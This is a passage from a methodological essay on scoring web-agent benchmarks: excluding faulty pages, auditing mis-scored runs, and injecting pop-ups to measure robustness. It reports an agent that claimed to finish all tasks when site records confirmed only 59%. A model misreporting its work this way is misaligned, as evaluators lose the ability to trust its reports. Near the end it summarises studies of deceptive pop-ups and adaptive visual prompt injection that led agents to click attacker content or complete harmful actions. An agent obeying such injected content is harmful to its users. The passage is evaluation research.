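4. Leaving them out therefore brings the score closer to the ability it should measure.

Whether a score should measure one ability depends on what the benchmark claims. A test of element selection can leave out a page with a banner that nobody could close, because it doesn't measure closing banners. A benchmark that reports its score as a success rate on shopping sites has a weaker case for leaving the page out, because real shops have banners and a customer's agent has to get past them. The builder should state the claim before excluding any trials.

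The claim that the page was at fault needs more care, because an overlay can cause very different problems.

| Situation | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No allowed action could succeed | On a saved page, a banner hides the whole target and its close button no longer works | Repair the page, or drop it for every agent |
| The step is harder but solvable | A pop-up covers the target, and its close button works | Keep the trial |
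| The agent caused the fault | The agent opened a chat window, which now covers the target | Keep the trial |

During a task, *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) deliberately places a full-screen overlay on the page that the agent can close. The agent may still see the controls underneath, but its clicks don't reach them until it closes the overlay. The software then records the recovery and stops inserting that overlay for the rest of the run. Because the page allows the agent to close the overlay, never closing it counts as the agent's failure.

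Whether a step is impossible also depends on which actions the benchmark permits. A tool that always clicks the centre of a button can't press one whose centre is covered, but an agent that chooses its own coordinates can click the part still visible. The page should stay in the score if any permitted action could succeed. Otherwise, the limits of one agent's software would be counted as a fault in the page.

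Moving pages are harder to classify because the fault lies in the timing between the page and the agent. In the banner test from *One Step, Four Clocks*, an agent that clicked before the banner opened would have hit the button. Another test made a balloon jump at 14 seconds, after the agent's typical response. The jump would not affect an agent that answers in five seconds, but it could make one that takes twenty miss the target. Dropping every trial in which the target moved before the click would therefore remove more failures from slow agents. If the benchmark measures only the choice of element, freezing the page for every agent is fairer.

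The last premise, that the evaluator can find the fault without looking at the agents, holds if a program checks the pages before any agent runs. A log of intercepted clicks doesn't satisfy it, because the log records an overlay only when an agent tries to click through it. An agent that closes the overlay first never appears in the log.

### Dropping pages and dropping trials

A page-level exclusion removes a page for every agent because of a fault found without looking at any agent's behaviour, so all agents are still scored on the same pages. A trial-level exclusion removes one agent's trial because of something that happened during it. Agents are then scored on different sets of pages, determined partly by their own actions.

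Suppose a benchmark has 200 pages with one task each, and 40 of them open with an overlay that the agent can close. Agents A and B each succeed on 112 of the 160 pages without an overlay. On the other 40, A always closes the overlay first and succeeds on 24, so its 16 failures have other causes. B succeeds on 10 and fails on 30 because it clicks the target without closing the overlay, which intercepts the click.

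| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 136/200 = 68.0% | 122/200 = 61.0% |
| Drop the 40 overlay pages for both agents | 112/160 = 70.0% | 112/160 = 70.0% |
| Drop only the trials with an intercepted click | 136/200 = 68.0% | 122/170 = 71.8% |

Counting every trial measures how often each agent succeeds on these pages as they are, and A leads by seven points. Dropping the 40 pages measures how often each succeeds when nothing is in the way, and they tie. Both scores are valid for what they measure. Dropping only the intercepted trials puts B ahead by almost four points, although B did no better than A on the clean pages and much worse on the others.

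The ranking reverses because the rule removes B's 30 failures on overlay pages but keeps its 10 successes, so B scores 100% on the pages it handled worst. All 16 of A's failures on those pages still count.

#### Bounds for the missing trials

Dropping trials gives the same score as assuming that the agent would have succeeded on them at the same rate as on the rest, an assumption that nothing in the data supports. For B, that means assuming about 21.5 successes in the 30 dropped trials, and (122 + 21.5)/200 is again 71.8%.

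A more honest approach is to calculate the lowest and highest scores that the agent could have had:

lowest = s/N and highest = (s + d)/N

Here s is the number of successes among the trials kept, d is the number of trials dropped, and N is the total. For B, counting all 30 dropped trials as failures gives 122/200, or 61%, and counting them all as successes gives 152/200, or 76%. A's score of 68% lies inside this range, so the data don't show that B would have beaten A if the overlays hadn't intercepted its clicks. B would have needed 14 more successes to match A.

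The bounds matter only if the evaluator wants to know what B would have done without the overlays. If the evaluator wants to know how B performs on the pages as they are, no results are missing. The 30 trials count as failures, and B's score is 61%.

#### A check on "impossible" pages

If a page is impossible, every agent fails on it, so dropping such pages removes the same number of failures from every agent and can't change their order. For example, if 20 of 200 pages are impossible, agents with 126 and 108 successes go from 63% and 54% to 70% and 60%. If the order does change, at least one agent must have succeeded on some of the dropped pages, so either those pages were solvable or the scoring was wrong. In the earlier example, A's 24 successes show that the overlay pages were solvable.

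Excluding a page for a good reason still changes what the score covers. If most of the dropped pages come from shops and news sites, the score reflects other kinds of sites more heavily.

#### When the agent chooses which trials count

The accessibility study by Mishra and colleagues shows how much a score can rise when a model's own behaviour determines which items count. In one set-up, the model could decline to judge an item, and it declined 92 of 250. It found 46 of the 78 reported faults, or 59%. Leaving out the items it declined raises this to 46 of 51, or 90%, which looks better than the interactive agents' 86% on all 78.

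However, another set-up that couldn't interact with the pages found 45 of the same 51 faults (88%), compared with 74% of the full set. The interactive agents found 42 (82%). The remaining items suited models that only look at a page. Mishra and colleagues therefore give scores for both sets. They likewise kept the items that depended on missing page behaviour in their main analysis and reported the scores without them separately.

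### How many recorded failures are wrong

Leaving a trial out of the score makes sense only if the agent didn't cause the failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to find out how common such cases are. Of these runs, 57 came from OSWorld and 93 from the public collection assembled for *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). The 93 were runs on WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose tasks involve images; WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, whose questions require research on the live web.

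GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then separately reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. The reviewers classified each run as a genuine failure, a success that the scoring program had rejected, a broken task, or unclear.

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | Rejected successes | Broken tasks | Unclear |
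|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The benchmarks gave the wrong result for 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). But only the seven broken tasks, 4.7% of the sample, might be left out of the score. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In an AssistantBench task, one search engine returned an error and the next showed a CAPTCHA.

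The 16 successes that were scored as failures should be rescored under a better rule, not excluded. In one, WebArena scored an agent as failing even though it had correctly listed five book recommendations, so excluding that run would discard correct work.

Repeating an action that had no effect was the most common problem among the 122 genuine failures, accounting for 36 of them. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. An overlay could start such a failure by intercepting the first click. But an agent that repeats the click until it runs out of steps has also failed to notice that nothing is happening, and dropping the trial would hide that weakness.

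These labels are uncertain. The four reviewers' estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 runs they all saw, though these runs included all the cases on which the models had disagreed. Without screenshots, one model found 8 rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. An evaluator who saves only text logs may therefore be unable to tell a page fault from an agent's mistake.

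#### Checking only the failures

Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit doesn't show how many recorded successes were wrong. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs, both successes and failures. The benchmarks' scoring programs passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. The experts judged about 16% of the runs that the programs passed to be failures.

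These errors can reverse a ranking. On WebArena, GPT-4o scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL when experts did the scoring (42.3% to 33.3%), but lower when the scoring program did (25.6% to 29.5%).

A review that covers only failures can raise a score but never lower it. Akkil and colleagues criticize Browser Use for this, because its staff checked the WebVoyager runs that an automatic scorer had marked "failure" or "unknown" but not those marked "success". An evaluator who looks for overlays only in failed trials makes a similar mistake, because they leave failures with overlays out of the score but still count successes with overlays.

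### Rules for failures on live sites

Akkil and colleagues also compared 11 published sets of WebVoyager results. Three, from the agents Wilbur and Agent-E, counted CAPTCHAs as failures, and the other eight didn't say how they treated them. Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues found that many of them were difficult but possible. The company Skyvern made some tasks easier, for instance by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars where the original asked for five.

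Their own version, Emergence WebVoyager, sets three rules:

- A person may help the agent only with a CAPTCHA, and only on a website that the task requires.
- The evaluator may repeat a trial only if an outside problem clearly caused the failure, such as a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests or a temporary outage.
- The evaluator may not repeat a trial because of a mistake in reasoning, execution or navigation. This includes bugs in the agent's software.

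The benchmark has 535 tasks: 35 on each of 14 websites and 45 that start from a search engine. Evaluators record a video of every run, and human annotators judge it against written criteria for each task. The annotators agreed on 95.9% of judgments. Operator's success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

Under these rules, a repeated trial replaces the failed one, so every agent still has a result for every task. Overlays aren't on the list of outside problems. An agent can usually close an overlay, so under the last rule, a failure caused by one would count against the agent.

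The main weakness is that someone who has already seen the failure decides whether an outside problem "clearly" caused it. Akkil and colleagues don't report how often they used help or repeats. Extra attempts can also inflate a score. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt would score 84% if the evaluator repeated every failure once. To avoid this, the evaluator could discard and repeat every trial that an outage affected, including the successes.

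#### Removing whole sites

Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded whole sites from Online-Mind2Web instead of single trials. They removed a site if at least half of the trials on it ended with the agent reporting a bot check or a similar block. This excluded nine sites, with 20 tasks in total, and they then tested every agent on the remaining 280.

This is close to page-level exclusion, but the evidence came from the agents' own final answers in two full runs. Both runs used versions of an agent design that was also scored. Six of the nine sites had only one task, and therefore two trials, so the evidence was sometimes thin. The science news site phys.org was dropped because one of its two trials was blocked, while apartments.com stayed even though 5 of its 16 were blocked.

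Some of the removed tasks were evidently solvable. The published scores with and without the exclusions imply that one agent completed 4 of the 20 removed tasks. On WebVoyager, the judge model marked 17 of the 107 removed tasks as completed, although some of those judgments may have been wrong. Loading each site several times with a simple script would give more independent evidence, but a script may trigger fewer bot checks than a long agent run.

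### A procedure that others can check

The following procedure covers overlays and moving pages, and most of it would work for other faults.

1. State what the score measures. For example, "how often the agent chooses the right element on a page with nothing in the way" justifies more exclusions than "how often the agent completes tasks on shopping sites".

2. Write the thresholds before running any agent. One possible rule is to drop a page if a 5 × 5 grid of hit tests finds no point on the target that can receive a click, and neither scrolling nor closing the overlay frees one. The exact threshold matters. *WebUI* (2023), a dataset of 400,000 web pages, reports that only a third of overlapping elements had more than 20% of their area covered. A rule that flags any overlap would therefore flag about three times as many elements as a rule that starts at 20%.

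In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan and colleagues saved each rule with a timestamp and a checksum before producing the data it applied to. They also logged ten later changes and decisions, noting what they had already seen each time. One rule said that a run was invalid if too many control clicks, made at the known centre of each target, gave a new result. In one run, 52% did, because the login had expired. After they renewed the login and repeated the run, the figure fell to 1.8%. Because the rule already existed, readers don't have to wonder whether the researchers discarded the first run because they disliked its result.

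3. Screen the pages without an agent. A script should open each page with the browser, window size and starting state that the agents will have, and then run the checks. A person or a script should also carry out the reference solution, because a target can pass every hit test and still do nothing. Dong and colleagues similarly recommend replaying a sample of tasks before release to confirm that they are solvable. If pages can move, the script should load each one several times and record when the movement happens.

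4. Check the detector against a hand-labelled sample. The sample needs pages that the detector flagged and pages that it passed, and the people labelling them shouldn't see any agent's results. Yuan and colleagues checked 30 of the targets that their program had flagged and confirmed 28. That measures false positives, but a sample of flagged cases can't reveal false negatives.

Suppose the detector flags 40 of 200 pages as having a covered target. People check all 40, along with 40 of the 160 pages that passed, and find that 4 of the flagged pages are fine and 2 of the passed pages have a covered target. So 90% of the detector's flags are correct. If the sample is typical, the detector missed about 8 of the 160 passed pages, which means it found 36 of about 44 covered targets, or 82%. With only 40 passed pages checked, the 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 2 to 26, so a larger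 sample would be worth the effort.

5. Repair pages where possible, and rerun every agent on them. Deleting a dead banner from a saved page is usually better than losing the page. Agents that had already succeeded must run again too, because otherwise only the agents that failed would get a second attempt.

6. Use one set of pages for all agents. Akkil and colleagues argue that when a task becomes impossible, its maintainers should remove it formally and recalculate all earlier scores. They can do this only if each team has published its result for every task and not just a total.

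7. Log the reason for every exclusion. Each entry should give the page, the fault, the measured value, the threshold, the date and the person who decided. Unclear cases need their own label. In a review of 360 rejected clicks, Yuan and colleagues couldn't classify 17. They estimated that 6.4% of the rejected clicks were correct, and showed that the figure would be 6.1% or 10.8% if all 17 went one way or the other.

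8. Publish scores with and without the exclusions. In the 200-page example, A's results are 112 of 160 clean pages and 24 of 40 overlay pages, and B's are 112 and 10. From these counts, readers can calculate both page-level scores and see that the two agents differ only in how they handle overlays.

Some faults appear only during a run, such as a server crash halfway through a task, so screening can't catch them. The evaluator should repeat those trials if possible. If not, the report should give the number of missing trials for each agent and the lowest and highest scores the agent could have received had they been completed.

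### No published counts for covered or moving targets

No web-agent benchmark seems to publish how many pages or trials it excluded because the target was covered or had moved. A few sources give related counts, but none separates out these causes:

- Yuan and colleagues set aside 103 of 5,073 interactive elements on Gitea because clicking inside them had no effect. They don't say how many of these were covered and how many had some other fault.
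- Pham-Dinh and colleagues generated training data with scripts that refused to click covered elements. Out of 5,785 attempts, 903 failed because the page didn't accept an action, for example because an element was hidden, covered or out of date.
- *WebUI* removed pages with very small, covered or invisible elements from one of its training sets but left its test set unchanged, so the filter didn't affect which pages counted towards a score.

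For Online-Mind2Web, Pham-Dinh and colleagues give a nine-row table of every site they removed for bot checks, with the number of tasks and blocked trials for each. A similar table for covered and moving targets would need only the screening results from step 3.

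## Testing interruptions instead of removing them

Excluding pages with pop-ups keeps the pop-ups from distorting the score, but then the benchmark doesn't test how the agent handles them. A benchmark can instead start with a page that has nothing in the way, add one known interruption, and run the same agent on both versions. The difference between the two results shows how much the interruption lowers the agent's score.

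### Measuring the cost

Suppose an agent attempts each of N tasks twice, once on a clean page and once with a cookie banner over the target. The paired difference in success is

paired difference = (gained − lost) / N

Here "lost" is the number of tasks the agent completes only on the clean page, and "gained" is the number it completes only with the banner. For example, out of 200 tasks, an agent might complete 110 both times, 26 only on the clean page and 6 only with the banner. It fails the remaining 58 both times. Its success rate falls from 68% to 58%, and the paired difference is (6 − 26)/200, or −10 points.

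Using the same tasks for both versions makes the estimate more precise, because a task that is hard for other reasons is hard in both versions, so its difficulty cancels out. In this example, the 95% interval runs from about −15 to −5 points. With a different set of 200 tasks for each version, it would run from about −19 to −1.

A banner rarely helps an agent, so the six gains are probably due to chance. Running the clean version twice would show how often the agent's results change between identical runs.

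The model, scaffold, instruction, page data, browser and scoring rule all have to stay the same. Window size matters too, because it determines what is hidden. *IGG* (Kim, Son and Oh, 2026), a benchmark in which agents have to uncover their targets, recreated 601 tasks in five window sizes, and only 127 still worked in all five.

The evaluator should set a step limit that allows for the extra steps an interruption adds. In *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people completed all the same tasks with and without pop-ups, but needed an average of 9.7 steps with them and 7.0 without. Under an eight-step limit, an attempt of average length with pop-ups would have counted as a failure.

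The tool that adds the interruption can also affect the result. Kara and colleagues therefore tested agents without their tool, with the tool passing everything through unchanged, and with the tool causing faults. The tool alone didn't lower success rates, but it made runs about 10% slower.

Recording whether the interruption appeared is also useful, because an agent that finishes in six seconds never sees a pop-up timed to appear after ten. Such a trial should stay in the comparison, since dropping it would be a trial-level exclusion.

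### IGG: uncovering the target before clicking it

IGG, published in October 2026, has 601 tasks in 16 controlled environments modelled on services such as Gmail, Spotify and Google Maps. In every task, something prevents the agent from clicking the target straight away. The instruction names the target but not the obstacle. For example, the instruction may be to click "Reply" on Minji's message, but the button appears only while the pointer is over that message.

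The agent sees only screenshots and can take up to eight actions, each a scroll, pointer movement, drag, wait or click. After each click, the software compares the identifier of the element that received the click with that of the target. If they match, the task ends as a success. Otherwise, the page responds as it normally would and the run continues. An agent therefore gets no credit for clicking the right place while a pop-up still covers it.

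Kim and colleagues ran each model once on every task. The task counts below follow from the published percentages.

| What the agent has to do first | Tasks | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll to a target outside the window | 167 | 15.0% | 86.2% | 93.3% |
| Hover to tell similar elements apart | 89 | 22.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Open a menu, tab or panel | 104 | 26.0% | 87.5% | 95.6% |
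| Close a pop-up | 53 | 56.6% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Wait for the target to become active | 70 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| Catch a target in a carousel or news ticker | 58 | 25.9% | 37.9% | 97.8% |
| Move a covering element aside | 60 | 1.7% | 40.0% | 88.9% |
| All tasks | 601 | 30.8% | 79.4% | 94.6% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded on 52 of the 53 tasks with a pop-up to close, but on only 24 of the 60 where it had to move an element covering its target. In one of these 60, the agent has to click a note called "QA Checklist" without deleting the note on top of it. A pop-up usually has a close button. Moving a note is harder because the agent has to work out where to grab it and where to drop it. A single score for all 113 tasks would be 67%, which would hide this difference.

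The human results come from 15 participants who attempted the same 21 tasks, three of each kind. GPT-5.5's lead over them on pop-ups is weak evidence that it handles pop-ups better than people do, because the participants saw only three pop-up tasks.

The best of the three open models tested, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, reached 31.6% overall. The reports describing the open models date from February 2025 to February 2026, and OpenAI has released models newer than GPT-5.5, including GPT 6.1 Sol, which Kerboua and colleagues tested. The 40.0% is one model's result, and newer models may do better.

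#### Helping a model past the obstacle

Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL different kinds of help to find out where it went wrong. They repeated two of the tests with GPT-5.4 Mini.

| Help | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 72.4% |
| Naming the type of action, such as a drag | 33.9% | Not tested |
| Describing the procedure | 56.9% | Not tested |
| Doing the action for the model | 81.9% | 90.4% |

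Once the target was exposed, Qwen3-VL usually recognised and clicked it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is carrying out the action that exposes the target. But a written description of the procedure closes about half of the gap between 30.8% and 81.9%, even though the model still has to perform every action itself. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out what to do and where.

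Dragging is an exception. Qwen3-VL never used a drag in the 59 failed runs that needed one. Even when given a description of the procedure, it solved none of a subset of eight such tasks. After extra training on other IGG tasks, it solved five of the eight without the description.

The version with the action already done is close to a clean page, so the difference of 51.1 points is close to a paired difference. It isn't exactly one, because a page with an opened menu may look different from one where the target was never hidden. The published results for this test also combine all seven kinds of obstacle, so they don't show how much pop-ups alone lower scores.

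Some IGG tasks also allow lucky guesses. On the hovering tasks, Qwen3-VL's successful runs were often shorter than the reference solution, which suggests that it sometimes clicked the right icon without hovering first. Such guesses seem to have been less of a problem on the pop-up tasks, where its successful runs were usually at least as long as the reference.

### Where to add the interruption

An evaluator can add an interruption to the network traffic, to the page's scripts or to the site's software. The choice affects which sites the test can use and how precisely the evaluator can control it.

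#### Changing the network traffic

WAREX, the tool by Kara and colleagues, is a proxy between the browser and the website. It can replace a page with an error message, delay a script, or add a pop-up to the HTML before the browser receives it. Neither the agent nor the benchmark needs new code, so WAREX works on both self-hosted and live sites.

The user chooses which web addresses to affect and how often. A fault can affect the third request for a page, every third request, or a set number of requests chosen at random. With the first two options, the faults repeat exactly if the agent sends the same requests. For the random choice, Kara and colleagues don't mention a seed, the starting value that makes random choices repeatable.

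They tested three benchmarks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These are the success rates:

| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 660 tasks | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL, 112 tasks | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager, 643 tasks on live sites | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

Adding an instruction to refresh the page after an error raised the WebArena results to 7.1% and 9.0%, so part of the original loss came from the agents not trying again. WebVoyager's live sites may also have changed between runs, but the fall from 42% to 2% is far too large for that to explain.

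WAREX can add ordinary pop-ups too. Kara and colleagues say that agents typically handled those with a close button correctly, but give no figures.

#### Building it into the page

In WebForge, Yuan and colleagues had AI agents add cookie banners, pop-ups and delays to the websites they generated. In one example they describe, a task about booking a wedding venue, a cookie banner opens one second after the page loads, and an offer of a private tour opens after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds. Once the agent being tested closes the offer, the browser stores that choice and the offer doesn't return.

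A checking agent tried this task before it was added to the benchmark. The tour offer covered the page at the agent's second step. Closing the offer and repeating the search took the agent two steps, and getting a date field to accept the right date took eight.

WebForge has no scores for the same tasks without interruptions, so its results show how well an agent copes with everything at once but not how much the pop-ups contributed to its failures.

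#### Changing the website

StressWeb compares how models perform with and without pop-ups. Bai and colleagues built ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and a ride-hailing service, with 149 tasks. Eight models attempted every task on the clean site and under six separate changes, one of which was pop-ups. The score is the share of checkpoints passed, such as opening the right page or filling in a required field, so a half-finished task earns some credit.

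| Condition | Average score of the eight models |
|---|---|
| Clean site | 53.9% |
| Messy or misleading HTML | 49.9% |
| Some clicks and text entries fail at random | 46.1% |
| Rotated, resized or shifted elements | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double-click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double-click, and the page doesn't say so | 26.2% |

Pop-ups lowered scores by an average of 10.9 points, but the drop varied by model. GPT-5.2 fell from 55.5% to 39.8%, and from fourth place to sixth. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 4.5 points, but it had the lowest clean score, 43.0%, and still finished seventh with pop-ups. A benchmark therefore needs to report both scores alongside the drop, because an agent that performs poorly can also have a small drop.

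The 100-step limit may account for some of the lost points. The models averaged 62 steps on the clean sites and 73 with pop-ups. All eight models date from 2025.

Bai and colleagues call their changes reproducible but don't mention a random seed. An evaluator can set how often pop-ups appear and how often actions fail. In the published tests, each affected action had a 35% chance of failing, so one model may have lost a harmless click while another lost the click that submitted a form.

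#### Changing one control

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) doesn't add interruptions, but its design shows how to change only one feature of an interface. For example, an agent has to choose a travel date either in a pop-up calendar or by typing it in a field. Both versions have the same instruction and the same rule for success, which checks the date that the site recorded. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, none of which depend on random timing. Of the variants, 82 change a single feature of the interface.

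Emelyanov and colleagues define the performance drop from a change as the success rate on the original tasks minus the success rate on their variants. Their published results give overall scores for 24 combinations of model and scaffold but don't separate originals from variants, so they don't include values for this drop.

The definition can also give misleading results when tasks have different numbers of variants. Suppose an agent always solves an easy task with four variants and never solves a hard task with one. Its success rate is 50% on the two originals and 80% on the five variants, so the change appears to raise success by 30 percentage points even though it has no effect. Comparing each variant with its own original avoids this problem.

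#### Seeds and rules for a fair interruption

The documentation for *PrimBench* describes 519 tasks and 530 altered versions on copies of seven services, including Amazon and Reddit. The alterations include cookie dialogs, surveys and overlays that intercept clicks. Each alteration takes a seed, so it behaves the same way on every run. The same check of the site's stored data determines success in both the original and altered versions. The documentation lists the models for the evaluation but gives no scores.

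*PrimBench* also counts an interruption as fair only if an attentive agent can notice it, a competent one can get past it with a few extra actions, and it corresponds to something that goes wrong on real websites. One overlay is a borderline case for the first condition because it is only 2% opaque. An agent that relies on screenshots would probably notice only that its clicks do nothing.

The designs compare as follows:

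| Benchmark | What the evaluator changes | When the interruption appears | Seed | Scores with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAREX | Network responses | On chosen or random requests | None mentioned | Yes, but not for ordinary pop-ups |
| WebForge | Page scripts | In the example, after 1 second and after a random 5 to 15 seconds | None mentioned | No |
| StressWeb | The website | At an adjustable frequency | None mentioned | Yes |
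| WebPageBench | One control or the colour theme | No interruptions, only a different interface | Not needed | None published |
| PrimBench | Stored data, network responses or the page | For dialogs, on a chosen page visit | Yes | None published |

### What random timing does to a comparison

WebForge's tour offer opens after a random delay of 5 to 15 seconds, so the chance that it is already open t seconds after the page loads is (t − 5)/10 for any t in that range. An agent that clicks "Search" after 8 seconds has a 30% chance of finding the offer in the way, while one that clicks after 12 seconds has a 70% chance. Over many tasks, the slower agent will be interrupted more often at that step, but on a single task either agent may be lucky.

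Fixing the random numbers removes luck from the timing. With Web Page Replay's script, for example, the tour offer would open after 9.62 seconds on every run if it used one of the page's first 25 random numbers. A separate seed for each task would keep some variety between tasks while giving every agent the same delay within each task.

The slower agent would still meet the offer at an earlier point in its work. That is fair in a test of how agents cope in real use, because slow agents do meet more timed pop-ups. To compare how well agents close a pop-up, it is better to tie the pop-up to an event, such as the agent opening its second page. A dialog in *PrimBench* works this way. Agents that take different routes may then meet the pop-up on different pages, so the event should be one that every successful route includes.

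### Clicking a pop-up, closing it and failing the task

An interrupted trial has at least three results worth recording. If a newsletter offer opens while the agent is trying to put a lamp in a shopping basket, the benchmark can record whether the agent clicked the offer, whether it closed the pop-up, and whether it put the lamp in the basket.

| What the agent does | Accepts the offer | Closes the pop-up | Completes the task |
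|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the offer and adds the lamp | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adds the lamp with a button beside the offer | No | No | Yes |
| Signs the user up, then adds the lamp | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closes the offer, then adds the wrong lamp | No | Yes | No |

The third agent signed its user up for emails the user didn't ask for, but a paired difference in task success wouldn't show this, because the agent completes the task with and without the pop-up. Counting only closed pop-ups would penalise the second agent, which did nothing wrong, and reward the fourth, which failed.

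The agent's own report can't replace any of these counts. In Emelyanov and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6-luna with one scaffold reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the sites' records confirmed only 59% of them.

#### Deceptive pop-ups

The distinction matters even more when a pop-up tries to trick the agent. Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang reported in 2024 that agents clicked such pop-ups in 86% of cases on average. Kara and colleagues found similar rates with GPT-4o and two open models on the 112 REAL tasks:

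| Model | Clicked the pop-up | Reported a problem at the start | Reported a problem later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 2.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.6% | 13.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.2% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

"Reported a problem" means that the agent declared the task impossible, which Kara and colleagues considered the right response if it came before the click. GPT-4o clicked more often than Qwen2.5-VL but also gave up more often after clicking. In other runs, the agent continued the original task on the wrong website. The click rate alone does not distinguish between these outcomes.

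*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, recording separately whether an agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it and completed the harmful action. Even with defences in place, agents completed the harmful action in about 92% of trials on average when the attacker could adapt to the defence. The earlier 86% figure counts clicks and comes from a different kind of test, so the two figures don't show that agents have become worse since 2024.

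### Do the results apply to real pop-ups?

A pop-up written for a benchmark may be easier or harder to close than one on a real site. WebForge's agents, for instance, replaced the browser's native alert boxes with messages inside the page, because many automated browsers can't dismiss the native ones. This keeps the task possible but leaves out an interruption that some real sites use. Bai and colleagues describe their changes as simplified versions of what happens on the web.

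Some evidence suggests that copies can stand in for real sites. Kim and colleagues tested four models on 16 pairs of tasks, one pair per environment, with one task on the copy and a matching one on the real service. Three of the models completed the same number in both settings (3, 6 and 9 of 16), and the fourth completed 4 on the copies and 5 on the real services, so the models ranked in the same order. But 16 tasks can't show whether the results for each kind of obstacle transfer to real sites, and GPT-5.5 wasn't among the four models.

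Whether a copy is realistic enough also depends on the claim it is used to support. If an agent repeatedly fails to close a simple dialog with a visible close button, it has a weakness that will probably matter on real sites too. The size of the performance drop is much less likely to be the same there.

An evaluator can use a replay archive to test an agent with a site's own banner, loading the same recording with and without a stored consent choice. A stored choice also affects other scripts, so the evaluator should check whether the two pages differ outside the banner.

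### How often should the interruption appear?

The other objection is that the evaluator can produce almost any score by choosing how many pop-ups to add. A benchmark with a pop-up in every task doesn't represent the web, and neither does one with none. The answer is to publish both scores and let readers combine them:

expected success = (1 − p) × clean success + p × interrupted success

Suppose agent A completes 68% of tasks on clean pages and 58% with a cookie banner, while agent B completes 64% and 61%. A completes more tasks overall if the banner appears in fewer than about 57% of them, and B completes more above that share.

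Measured frequencies of cookie notices fall on both sides of this point. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found them on 51% of sites visited from the UK, a rate at which A would lead by 62.9% to 62.5%. Prasad and colleagues found them on at least 60% of a different set of sites visited from France, Germany and Ireland, and at 60% B would lead by 62.2% to 62.0%. Such small leads would mean little in practice, but if a benchmark published only one combined score, its choice of p would determine whether A or B ranked first.

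The formula assumes that each affected task has one interruption and that the tasks resemble those in the test, though neither is guaranteed. Kara and colleagues delayed five script files per task and found almost no effect on WebVoyager's live sites, which load many scripts. They found a larger effect on WebArena and REAL, whose simpler sites load few scripts, so the same number of faults disturbed them much more.

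Several pop-ups in one task may also reduce an agent's performance by more than the sum of their separate effects, for example if the agent loses track of the task or reaches the step limit. An evaluator could test this with StressWeb by raising the pop-up frequency while keeping the tasks the same. The published results cover only one moderate setting, so they don't show whether doubling the number of pop-ups would double the drop in performance.
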